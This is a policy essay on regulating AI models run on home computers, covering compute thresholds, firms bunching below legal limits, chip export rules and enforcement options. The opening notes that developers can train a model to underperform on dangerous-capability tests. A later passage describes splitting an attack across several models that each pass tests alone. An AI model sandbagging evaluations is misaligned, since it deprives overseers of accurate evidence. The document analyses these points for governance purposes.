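Testing has serious weaknesses, however, as Pistillo and colleagues explain in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Testers have no standard method, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can change the result. Test questions leak into training data. Developers can train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous skills. Proving that a model lacks an ability is also much harder than proving that it has one. Tests of skills related to biological weapons also need rare expertise and may involve secret information.

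Testing a local AI model could cost little per user, because a regulator would test the model rather than each user. If a thorough test cost £200,000 and 100,000 people downloaded the model, the cost would be £2 per person. However, a regulator cannot test thousands of modified versions, so it would have to rely on testing the original with its safeguards removed.

The last candidate is use, which includes how many people a model serves, whether it can reach the internet, and whether it can act without a person approving each step. Some laws already classify AI by use. Colorado's 2024 law, for example, defined a system as high-risk if it played a substantial part in consequential decisions on matters such as loans or housing. Users know how their own models are used, but officials usually don't, and a user can turn on internet access in seconds.

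### Training compute as a first filter

Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, and Pistillo and colleagues give a careful defence of it. Every developer needs compute, and more of it generally produces a more capable model. Training compute is a number, so nobody has to argue about what it means for a model to be "advanced". Developers can estimate it before training, and someone else can check it afterwards, for instance from the chip-hours on a cloud company's bill. Because the largest training runs are so expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies.

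In their scheme, crossing the compute threshold would trigger a closer look, including tests of what the model can do. They do not treat compute as a measure of danger.

Most of these advantages help a regulator dealing with a developer. Someone running a model at home has only the file, and can't tell from it how much compute was used to make the model. Compute could still help a regulator decide which models to test, but users would need the results, perhaps as a public list of models and their tiers.

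Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous models need very little compute. Researchers once reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons. To address this kind of risk, President Biden's executive order set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of the general one. Officials would find the lower threshold hard to enforce, because they would have to verify how much of the training data was biological.

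They also suggest that open-weight models may need a lower threshold than closed ones for some duties, because other people can retrain them and nobody can recall them. The lower threshold would apply to every model the public can run at home.

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued against compute thresholds in 2024. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. Training compute also does not account for what people do with a model after training.

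Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that compute thresholds will always cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Their example is Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text. A threshold might push developers towards such designs for reasons unrelated to safety.

Both sides agree that compute is only a proxy, but they disagree about whether it is good enough to decide which models get a closer look. Compute was probably good enough when training was the main way to make a model more capable.

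### What reasoning models and distillation changed

*Reasoning models* work through a problem at length before they answer, so they use more compute each time someone runs them. This can partly replace training compute. In a hypothetical example from Ansari, a capability that would normally need 10²⁶ operations of training needs only 10²⁴, because the model reasons for longer or tries repeatedly. That reduction would take a model from California's threshold to well below the EU's upper one.

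Someone with a home computer can get better results from the same model by running it repeatedly. Suppose a model solves a programming task on 10% of attempts, and the user has software that can tell when a solution works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The extra attempts take more time and electricity but don't change the model or its training compute.

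Home hardware limits this somewhat, because long reasoning uses up memory and a single graphics card is slow. A patient user can make up for the slow speed by leaving the machine running overnight.

Tools also add capability after training. A model that can run programs, keep notes and search the web may complete tasks it could not complete through chat alone. Pistillo and colleagues report that improvements after training can raise performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could therefore perform like one trained with up to 3 × 10²⁵.

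Ansari examined 20 ways to govern models while they are running and found that major providers already had the basic technology for 15 of them. For example, a provider can count the tokens each customer uses or cut off an account. Ansari based these ratings on commercial services and treated local deployment as a limit on their coverage. When someone runs a downloaded model at home, no provider is there to count the tokens. A tier based on the compute used to run a model would therefore require monitoring software on private machines, which is much more intrusive than checking the size of a file.

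*Distillation* creates a different gap, because a small "student" model trained on the outputs of a larger "teacher" acquires some of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's frontier law, as signed in December 2025, covered models distilled from those above its threshold. The EU's total includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but that adds little. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a teacher that used 100 billion parameters at a time and generated a trillion tokens would add 2 × 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of the EU's upper threshold. The far larger amount of compute used to train the teacher would not count towards the student's total.

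Ansari still regards training compute as a useful way to pick out models for scrutiny, and that seems right for the largest ones. It is much less useful for home machines, because the models a compute filter is most likely to miss are small, distilled and good at reasoning, and those are the ones that fit on a gaming card. An allowance for local AI should therefore rely mainly on measured capability, and either high training compute or strong benchmark scores should be a reason to test a model.

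### Where to put the cut-off

Any measure will sort some deployments wrongly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 deployments are dangerous, and a test catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. About six harmless deployments would then face extra checks for every dangerous one caught, and two dangerous ones would get through.

These numbers are invented, and dangerous deployments are probably much rarer in practice. If only one in 100,000 were dangerous, the same test would flag more than 6,000 harmless users for each dangerous one it caught.

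With a stricter cut-off, a regulator can catch more dangerous deployments but will also flag more harmless users. The next table assumes that each wrongly flagged user loses £500 in fees and delay, and that catching a dangerous deployment prevents all its harm. The last four columns give the total cost in thousands of pounds for different amounts of harm per missed deployment.

| Cut-off | Dangerous caught | Harmless flagged | £5,000 of harm each | £50,000 each | £200,000 each | £1 million each |
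|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 50 | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Lenient | 5 | 10 | 30 | 255 | 1,005 | 5,005 |
| Middle | 8 | 50 | 35 | 125 | 425 | 2,025 |
| Strict | 9 | 198 | 104 | 149 | 299 | 1,099 |
| Check everyone | 10 | 990 | 495 | 495 | 495 | 495 |

The lenient cut-off is cheapest when a missed deployment does £5,000 of harm, the middle one when it does £50,000, and the strict one when it does £200,000. At £1 million, checking everybody is worth it, even though 99% of them are harmless.

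For the worst harms, the figure in the top row has to be the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-10,000 chance of a £10 billion disaster counts as £1 million, which justifies checking everyone. If the true chance is one in a million, it counts as £10,000, and the middle cut-off is best. No experiment can currently establish which probability is right, so people who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree completely about where to set its threshold.

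The number of people a regulator can reasonably flag also depends on the burden of being flagged. If flagged people only had to fill in a free online form, as the FAA's task force wanted for drone registration, that number could be far higher. But a form stops nobody by itself, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to fill it in honestly. Light duties can start at a low threshold, while a licence that takes weeks to get needs a much higher one.

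### Why capability and effect need separate scales

The remaining question is whether one scale can cover everything. A charity might run a small model to answer questions about welfare benefits for 5,000 people a year. If 2% of them get a wrong answer that costs them £50, the model does about £5,000 of harm a year. A researcher might run a very capable model on a computer that never goes online. If there is a one-in-a-million chance each year that someone uses it to cause £5 billion of damage, the expected harm is also £5,000 a year.

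A single risk score would put these two deployments in the same tier, although they need different rules. The charity's mistakes are frequent, small and mostly fixable, so it should check samples of the answers and give people a way to complain. The rules for the researcher's model should address who can access the computer and whether a private person should have that model at all, because a complaints procedure would not reduce the risk it poses.

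A scale based only on capability would wrongly place no duties on the charity, because its model is weak. A scale based only on use would put the researcher in too low a tier, because the model serves one person and has no internet connection, even though an offline model can still explain to its user how to attack other systems.

British drone rules use two scales: the drone's weight and how close it flies to people. The CAA's *Opinion and Instruction Document* explains that drones under 250 grams can fly over people not involved in the flight. In the category for flying far from people, pilots must keep the drone at least 50 metres away from them. This fits Stockwell and Schulman's finding that much of the risk depends on who is underneath. The case for using two scales for AI is extrapolated from drones, since no AI study appears to have tested the idea.

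A regulator can also rely more on the capability scale than on the scale of use. A downloaded model's basic abilities stay much the same unless someone retrains it or gives it new tools, but its use can change quickly, as when the researcher plugs in a network cable or the charity lets its model send payments. If a model could do only limited damage, the regulator can reasonably trust users to stay within the conditions for private use. For a model that could help cause a disaster, a promise to keep it offline is weak protection, so the capability scale needs a ceiling that applies however the owner intends to use the model.

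## How do people and firms behave around a threshold?

Any ceiling on capability gives developers and users a reason to stay just below it. Some will build or run less dangerous models, while others will change only the number that the threshold is based on. Tax and employment law offer the best evidence on both responses, because their records cover very many firms.

### Measuring bunching

To measure bunching, researchers estimate how many cases would have fallen near the threshold without bunching. They usually set aside the cases close to the line, fit a smooth curve to the rest and extend the curve across the gap. They then subtract the curve's estimate from the actual number of cases on the favourable side, and the difference is the bunching.

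Suppose a legal duty starts at 50 employees. The figures here are invented.

| Employees | Firms expected from the curve | Firms counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1,000 | 1,100 | +100 |
| 49 | 970 | 1,270 | +300 |
| 50 | 940 | 600 | −340 |
| 51 | 910 | 850 | −60 |

The 400 extra firms below the line and the 400 missing above it suggest that about 400 firms kept themselves under it. The count can't show whether they turned workers away or hired them and reported a smaller number.

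### France's 50-employee line

French firms with 50 or more employees have long had to set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff), share profits with their workers and meet several other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what these duties cost. Its main figures come from manufacturers in 2000.

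The number of firms normally falls with size so regularly that it forms a straight line on logarithmic scales. The French line had a bulge that began at about 46 employees and a dip from 50 to about 58, after which it continued at the same slope but lower down. The lower line suggested that the duties cost more with every extra worker, like a tax on wages. The researchers put that tax at 2.3%, partly offset by a fixed saving of 0.941 of one worker's annual wage, so for a firm with 50 workers:

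cost = 50 × 0.023 − 0.941 = 0.21 of one worker's annual wage

That is a modest sum for one firm, but their headline estimate of the loss for the whole country was 3.4% of GDP. Much of the difference comes from an assumption about pay. If wages could fall freely to absorb the cost, the loss would be 1.3% of GDP, nearly all of it the expense of complying. The 3.4% estimate is based on the assumption that French wages fall only part of the way, so some people lose their jobs.

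That evidence came mainly from the headcounts firms reported in their tax returns. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) rebuilt the headcounts from payroll records, which employers must file for each worker, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring fewer workers than their payroll showed rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Firms with 50 workers on their payroll were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

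Firms could do this because the tax office had no reason to check a headcount that didn't affect their tax. The declared headcount was often the only figure that unions and employees could see. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the *declared* headcount reached 50, but did not jump when the real headcount reached 50. Staff could see the full records through an auditor, but only a works council could appoint one.

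Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much. They noted that employers risked heavy fines and that employees at firms just below the threshold worked about 3.6% more hours a year, which looks like a real response. They also got similar costs from payroll data, because their estimate depends more on the downward shift in the firm-size distribution beyond 50 workers than on the spike. But the evidence of false reporting is very strong, and it makes the 3.4% figure hard to rely on, since a firm that hides its 50th worker has not stopped growing. Askenazy and colleagues found that firms just above and just below the threshold grew at similar rates, though they give no total cost.

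A later official review reached a conclusion between the two. In *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif*, Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025) counted 1,213 firms with 49 employees in the 2018 tax returns and only 537 with 50, but found no such drop in payroll data. They did find a slight surplus of firms with 30 to 49 employees, averaging about 4,370 a year. If all of those firms had grown past the threshold, France would have had 15% more firms with 50 or more employees in 2018. They are cautious about attributing the surplus to the threshold, because other factors could also distort the distribution of firm sizes.

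A threshold can also have a large effect that doesn't show up in a count of nearby firms. Until 2009, Finland charged a higher payroll tax to firms whose equipment and buildings lost more than €50,500 in value a year. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, estimate that this policy cut the number of firms above the threshold by 18%, and that the shortfall extended to firms at more than eight times the threshold.

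The effect builds up because a firm that holds back its growth one year starts the next year smaller. The paper's simplest model has only small and large firms. If 10% of small firms become large each year and 10% of large firms become small, half of all firms end up large. If a threshold deters a fifth of the small firms that would have grown, only 8% of small firms grow each year, and the share of large firms settles at 8 ÷ (8 + 10), or 44%. Similarly, a count of AI models just under a legal limit would miss any developer who gave up on larger models long before reaching the limit.

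### Chips built to the export limits

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it reached two limits at once, one for processing speed and one for how fast it exchanged data with other chips. The score for processing speed was trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. It exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the other limit.

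Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800, which was just as fast but had slower connections. It later modified the more powerful H100 in the same way to make the H800. A chip was restricted only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to lower just one figure.

| Chip for China | Speed score | Connections (GB per second) | Limit it stayed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800, 2022 | 4,992 | 400 | 600 GB per second |
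| RTX 4090 D, 2023 | About 4,700 | Not tested | Score of 4,800 |
| H20, 2024 | 2,368 | 900 | Score of 2,400 |

Training spreads the work over many chips that constantly exchange data, so slower connections hamper it, but engineers can work around this. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have these slower connections.

In October 2023, the department dropped connection speed from the measure, and a speed score of 4,800 became enough on its own to require a licence. It also added *performance density*, which is the speed score divided by the chip's area. A data-centre chip with a score as low as 1,600 could need a licence if its performance density was high enough. The density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones that were equally powerful together.

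The density test left out chips not designed or marketed for data centres, so a gaming card only had to score under 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scored nearly 5,300. In December 2023, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, with 11% fewer processing cores, and said it was about 5% slower in games. It kept the 4090's 24 GB of memory, so it could run the same local AI models slightly more slowly.

Nvidia made the H20 for data centres. It had about 15% of the H100's processing speed but more and faster memory, so it was poor for training models but good for running them. In April 2025 the government also required a licence for the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. By July it had told Nvidia that it would grant licences.

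American regulators learned that how a rule combines its measures matters a great deal. If a rule covers only chips that exceed both of its limits, a designer can avoid it by reducing whichever measure is cheaper to reduce, but if exceeding either limit is enough, the designer has to stay under both. Even then, the rule controls only the qualities it measures, and the 2023 limits did not cover memory speed.

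### Lower risk, same risk or a false number

Staying under a threshold can mean three quite different things, and each needs its own answer from a regulator.

| Response | Example | What happens to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A redesign that lowers the risk | A homeowner cuts a planned extension back to 3 metres | The neighbour keeps more light |
| A redesign that meets the number and keeps the risk | Nvidia slows the A800's connections | Buyers can still train powerful models |
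| False reporting | A French firm leaves its 50th worker off the tax return | Nothing changes except the form |

Some cases belong in two rows, depending on which harm the law is meant to prevent. A 249-gram drone does less damage when it falls than a heavier one, but it can film people just as well. The H20's reduced capability mattered for training models but hardly for running them. A regulator therefore has to decide which harm it wants to prevent before it can judge whether a redesign is welcome.

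Better measures deal with the second row, but preventing false reporting requires a number that someone else has already checked. France had such a number in its payroll records but didn't use it. Simple checks can help too. Austaxpolicy, a website about tax research, describes small businesses that cluster under income ceilings mainly by adjusting what they report or by shifting income within the household. It recommends looking for signs such as round numbers and leaving genuine businesses alone.

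### Have developers sized AI models to legal lines?

There appears to be no published evidence that a developer has deliberately kept a model just under a legal threshold. This is not very reassuring, because the EU's duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, many developers don't publish their training compute, and there are far too few large models for a test like the French one.

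Developers can design models to fall just under a threshold, because they already size models to fit hardware. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it said the larger would run on a single 80 GB data-centre chip and the smaller on a device with 16 GB of memory. This practice would make it harder to detect bunching caused by a law. If a law set a limit at 32 GB, models might cluster just below it only because a popular gaming card has that much memory. Researchers would need to compare model sizes before and after the law took effect.

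Drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari lists four ways to get more ability from a model without crossing a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a trained model, or use extra computation each time the model runs. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, has much the same effect.

All of these have honest uses, chiefly saving money, so using them doesn't prove anything about a developer's motives. Ordinary progress can also take a developer under a threshold by accident. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a model that needs 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations today could be matched nine months later with 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU's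 upper threshold.

Users could also combine several small allowances. Suppose the law let anyone run AI on a machine with up to 32 GB of graphics memory. Six linked machines at that limit would have 192 GB, enough to hold the 160 GB of weights in GLM-5.3 Flash, a model the limit was presumably meant to exclude. Splitting a model across home machines works, though it makes the model slow.

Users can also divide a task among several low-tier models. One could search code for flaws, another could write the attack and a third could check whether it works. Each model might pass a capability test by itself, so a regulator would have to test models in combination, and there are far more combinations than models.

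### Remedies and what they cost in certainty

The simplest remedy is to make duties grow gradually. Suppose a developer must spend £100,000 on safety checks once a model scores 50 on a capability test. If its model scores 51, the developer could save £100,000 by making the model two points worse. If the required spending instead rose steadily from nothing at 40 points to £100,000 at 60, the same reduction would save only £10,000.

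The drawback of a slope is that everyone on it needs an exact score, whereas a single line requires most people to know only which side they are on. An exact figure can take years to settle. In one French case described by Askenazy and colleagues, workers went to court in 2009 over unpaid profit shares. It took until 2017 to establish that the firm had employed 50.31 workers in November 2004, not 49.98 as the employer's auditor had calculated. Some duties, such as holding a licence, can't increase gradually because they either apply or don't.

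France has tried spreading the change over time instead. Since 2020, a firm takes on the duties at a threshold only after five consecutive years at or above it, and one full calendar year below restarts the count. Mikayelyan and colleagues found that the gap at 50 employees in tax returns had narrowed by 2022, but it was already narrowing before the law took effect. In payroll data, firms grew faster in the later years, but those with 30 to 50 employees did not stand out, and they attribute the growth more to a strong job market than to the law. Five years would be far too long for AI, since open-weight models now match the frontier within months, but a few weeks' grace would help someone whose model moves up a tier after new tests.

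*Aggregation rules* add together things that people might otherwise split. English planning law, for example, counts a new extension together with the earlier one it joins. French law can treat linked companies as a single unit and add up their staff. Mikayelyan and colleagues saw no sign that firms near 50 employees were joining or creating groups to escape the duties, and suggest such rules are part of the reason.

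An aggregation rule for AI would need to define what counts as one user. Four students who share a house and each own a gaming card are probably four users, unless they link the cards together. Repeated fine-tuning also raises an aggregation problem. If a rule applied to alterations that used more than a third of the original training compute, two rounds of 20% would escape it unless the law added them up. California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, set a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new model, rather than a derivative of the old one, only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

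Adding up past changes also requires records, and a permission-free allowance is attractive largely because it doesn't need any. A homeowner can look at the house to see what a previous owner built, but someone who downloads a model that several strangers have altered in turn can't see how much compute each of them used.

*Anti-avoidance clauses* go furthest, letting officials disregard an arrangement that follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. Britain's General Anti-Abuse Rule has done this for tax since 2013, but only for arrangements that could not reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action. A similar clause for AI would let a regulator put a model in a higher tier if its developer had designed it mainly to avoid that tier.

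The drawback is that complying with the published number no longer guarantees safety from the law. The chip rules came close to this in practice. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limits and it still enabled AI, she would control it "the very next day". Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the published limits, but the government restricted it anyway, and the company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments.

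A large company can employ lawyers to judge that risk, but someone with a laptop can't, and has no way of knowing why a developer chose a model's size. It would be fairer to apply anti-avoidance clauses to developers and sellers, and to let home users rely on a published list of models and their tiers. Users who downloaded a model while the list allowed it could keep using it for a fixed period after the regulator moved it to a higher tier, much as English homeowners with prior approval can finish their work after a council withdraws the right. Even a short period might be too long for a model that could help cause a disaster.

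## Can limits on private machines be enforced?

A public list of permitted models would help honest users, but officials couldn't use it to find out who was running a model above the limit. Nobody outside a house can see a model running on an offline computer, so enforcement can't rely on complaints from neighbours the way planning enforcement does.

Downloading a model leaves a few traces, but they hardly stand out. At 100 megabits a second, the 16 GB file of a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 21 minutes to download, and the 160 GB of GLM-5.3 Flash takes about three and a half hours. The internet provider can see how much data the customer received and roughly where it came from, but encryption hides the file itself, and the biggest computer games are nearly as large as GLM-5.3 Flash. Running the model leaves even less evidence, because an RTX 5090 at full power uses nearly 14 kilowatt-hours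 a day whether it is running a model or a game.

The best evidence is the weights on the machine and the prompts that some programs save there in readable form. Police can find both if they have grounds to seize the computer and the owner has not deleted or encrypted them. Police will usually have those grounds only if they already suspect the owner of something else.

### The example of unlicensed radio

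Radio regulators have long regulated huge numbers of small devices in private homes. Under Part 15 of the US Federal Communications Commission's rules, anyone can use a low-power device such as a Wi-Fi router or a baby monitor without a licence. Before selling a device, the manufacturer has to show that the design meets technical limits, usually by having a laboratory test a sample. A typical limit for Wi-Fi is 1 watt of transmitter power.

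The owner needs no permission to use the device but must not cause harmful interference to licensed services. If the FCC tells the owner that the device is causing such interference, the owner must stop using it until the problem is fixed, even if it meets every technical limit. This is stricter than permitted development, where a homeowner who stays within the limits can keep the extension even if a neighbour objects. Hobbyists may build up to five devices for their own use without having them tested, provided they follow good engineering practice. A similar exception could cover people who fine-tune a model at home and keep it to themselves.

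There appears to be no official figure for how many household devices comply. The best-known failure involved businesses. Some outdoor Wi-Fi equipment shares frequencies with the radars used to warn airports of dangerous winds, so it must switch channels when it detects one. In 2009 the aviation authorities noticed interference with the radar serving San Juan airport in Puerto Rico, and investigators traced it to internet providers' outdoor transmitters. A decade later the FCC was still proposing to fine providers there for the same problem.

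Tracing interference can be quick once someone complains. In April 2013 a mobile phone company reported interference at its masts near Tampa, Florida, during the morning and evening commutes. FCC agents with direction-finding equipment took ten days to trace it to a jammer in a commuter's car. The driver admitted using it for up to two years. Jammers are illegal, so this was not a Part 15 device, but agents trace both in the same way.

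The first half of the Part 15 method suits AI well, because a regulator could test a model before its release and leave users alone. The second half is harder to copy, because a transmitter that causes interference can be located by its signal, while an email written by an offline model can be traced, at best, to the account that sent it.

### Drones that identify themselves

American drone rules try to solve this problem by requiring most drones over 250 grams to broadcast their identity and position, a system called Remote ID. The aviation regulator calls it a "digital license plate," according to *Drones* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

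Compliance was poor at first. The regulator, the FAA, extended the original deadline of September 2023 to March 2024. *Drone Manufacturers Tested for Remote ID Compliance* (Wylie, 2024) reported that five of the seven manufacturers tested by SkySafe still did not comply by then. SkySafe sells drone-tracking data, so it has an interest in the subject. Rupprecht Law, a law firm, later counted 4,612 registered aircraft from four makers that appeared not to comply, about 62% of those makers' total. That implies a total of only about 7,500 aircraft, a tiny part of the American fleet, so the percentage is weak evidence about drones in general. The firm thinks many of the operators don't know about the rule.

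Even when a drone broadcasts its Remote ID signal correctly, the signal helps only if someone can use it. The local police forces that GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID, and the FAA had no timetable for giving them access to the registration data behind it. GAO's *As Drones Take Flight, So Do Concerns About Safety* (2024) lists finding the operator among the biggest problems for police dealing with unauthorised flights.

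By January 2026 the FAA had built a system that lets authorised users look up registrations, and in March it demonstrated a related application to police at a conference. But GAO still lists as open its recommendation about a separate Homeland Security app, which the department had expected to finish by August 2025. An AI register would need the same kind of investment, and unregistered models would be harder to notice than unregistered drones, which police can at least see or hear.

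### Where a rule could apply

A government can also act at other places in the supply chain, which are called *control points*. The table compares five of them.

| Control point | What it can see | What it misses | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, test results and the decision to publish | What people do with the weights later | Low, since the checks do not involve users |
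| Download site | Accounts, files and download times | Other sites and copies passed by hand | A record of who took which model |
| Chip or computer maker | Sales, and perhaps how much computing a new chip does | Older chips, and usually which model is running | High if the machine reports to anyone |
| Internet-facing service | Requests, payments and attacks that reach it | Anything done offline | Moderate, and higher if it inspects customers' work |
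| User, after harm | Whatever investigators recover | Harm that nobody reports or can trace | High for suspects, low for everyone else |

Developers are the easiest to regulate, and the federal government already reviews their new models informally. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls these reviews a "de facto" licensing system and complains that the administration has not published the framework behind it. But regulating developers works only until they publish a model's weights, since nobody can recall the weights afterwards, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary*.

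If 100,000 people have a copy of a model when a government bans it, and 99% of them delete it, 1,000 people still have one and can make more. A ban on future releases could still do some good, because old copies don't improve by themselves, while software companies keep fixing the flaws those copies can find. There is little such protection against biological threats, because human vulnerabilities can't be patched the way software flaws can.

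Foreign releases weaken national rules further. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 from China in July, as Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, and no American approval rule would have bound it directly. Open-weight models have also avoided American export licensing so far because nobody can practically contain them once they are public, according to Tech Policy Press. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

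### Download sites

A ban on a foreign model would therefore have to target the organisations that distribute or host it. Tech Policy Press, in an article on open-weight models and risk review, says an American ban could reach cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face, but would drive the banned models underground. People could still get them through file-sharing networks, foreign sites and USB sticks.

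The site could look for banned files by their *hashes*, short codes calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single parameter changes the hash completely, so a renamed and slightly altered copy would get through unless the site compared the weights more closely. Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Hugging Face has more than two million public models, many of them modified versions of others.

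Another option is to let only identified people download the most capable models. Just Security objects that identity checks would destroy the core of open access and do little about domestic misuse. The first objection is persuasive for small models, because the records would show who had downloaded, say, a medical or political chatbot. The second is slightly overstated, since having to give their names would deter some offenders.

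Identity checks would deter ordinary users much more than determined criminals. Suppose 100,000 people want a model and ten of them plan to misuse it. If the checks put off 99% of the ordinary users but only half of the criminals, nearly 99,000 harmless people would lose access and five dangerous ones would still get the model. That loss of access would be far too great to justify for preventing petty fraud, but it might be acceptable for a model that could help cause a disaster.

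### Meters and locks inside chips

Some researchers would put the control in the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such mechanisms by how close they are to working. Several of the ones available now depend on a cloud company's records, so they don't cover home computers. They include billing data and software that recognises AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic. The software was 95% accurate in tests where nobody was trying to evade it.

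A meter built into the chip could enforce limits on a private machine. In one design that Ansari describes, small security blocks track how much computing the owner has permission to do and disable the chip when the allowance runs out. Space on the chip is not the obstacle, because each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100.

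Chips that enforce limits would be hard to secure and slow to spread. The owner of a home computer can open the case and attack the chip directly, and nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before such chips are sufficiently widespread. If work began now, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and late 2034. People could also keep using their old graphics cards.

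Counting operations would be a poor way to monitor local use anyway. Running a 32-billion-parameter model takes roughly 64 billion operations per token, so a 20,000-token answer takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁵. A gaming card that performs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could do that arithmetic in under seven seconds, although fetching the weights from memory makes the real wait much longer. An evening of video games would use far more operations than that answer. According to research that Ansari cites, lowering the limit enough to catch small models would disrupt much legitimate academic and business work.

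Most of these mechanisms were designed to detect training, and Ansari found no comprehensive framework for governing the computing used to run models. A chip would have to examine the user's software to identify which model was running.

Gomes is more hopeful about hardware. He argues that restricting access to open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards unmonitored use. As evidence that people work around restrictions, he cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using prohibited public online AI tools. The survey shows that people ignore workplace rules, but not that a law on local models would have the same effect.

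His alternative has three basic rules. Chips would keep signed records of large training runs. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, with protection against copying. Hardware would have to check in periodically and would lose some capabilities if it missed the deadline. Offline machines could use licences stored on the chip and renewed from time to time.

The second rule would make the most capable models much less open, because someone who downloaded the weights could not run them without an approved machine. Gomes warns that governments could threaten civil liberties by using the same controls to monitor research or shut down computing they dislike. He proposes public logs, approval by several parties and rules that expire unless renewed. Those safeguards are sensible for data centres, but putting a chip that needs periodic approval in a home computer would defeat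 the purpose of an allowance that lets people run models without asking.

Recording sales of very large machines would be a more modest step. Few households want a server with eight B300 chips, so a register of buyers would affect few private individuals. The register would miss second-hand servers and anyone who linked several gaming cards together.

### Services that connect to the internet

Companies that host models can act much faster than any of these. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Khawam, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers. An article in the Harvard Law Review says it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt. The order still worked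 within days, which no order about downloaded weights could have done. An article in Lawfare pointed out that a Chinese laboratory released an open-weight model the next day.

Cloud companies that rent out chips can also cut off people who misuse open-weight models on rented machines, although Ansari notes that a customer can split work between several companies. Requiring cloud companies to verify large customers would intrude less on privacy than putting a meter in every home computer. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, likewise argues that firms providing access to models are often best positioned to deal with misuse.

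A model on a home computer usually has to reach someone else's system to hurt them. A bank can delay an unusual payment, and an email company can limit how many messages a new account sends, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. These defences would work against any model, including one a user obtained illegally, and they don't require access to the user's computer. They can't stop someone from making abuse images or planning a biological attack offline.

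### Are model weights protected speech?

An American law against publishing weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. If weights count as speech, the government might have to meet strict scrutiny, a demanding test similar to the one in Montana's law. Otherwise, it would have much more freedom to restrict publication.

The argument goes back to Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who sued in the 1990s because export rules stopped him from publishing his encryption code without permission. A federal appeals court ruled for him because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then settled. The ruling is therefore not binding, though other courts have followed its reasoning.

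Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights are different because nobody uses them to communicate. They are billions of numbers that control what a machine does, and even an expert can't read them. He borrows law professor Orin Kerr's example that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech.

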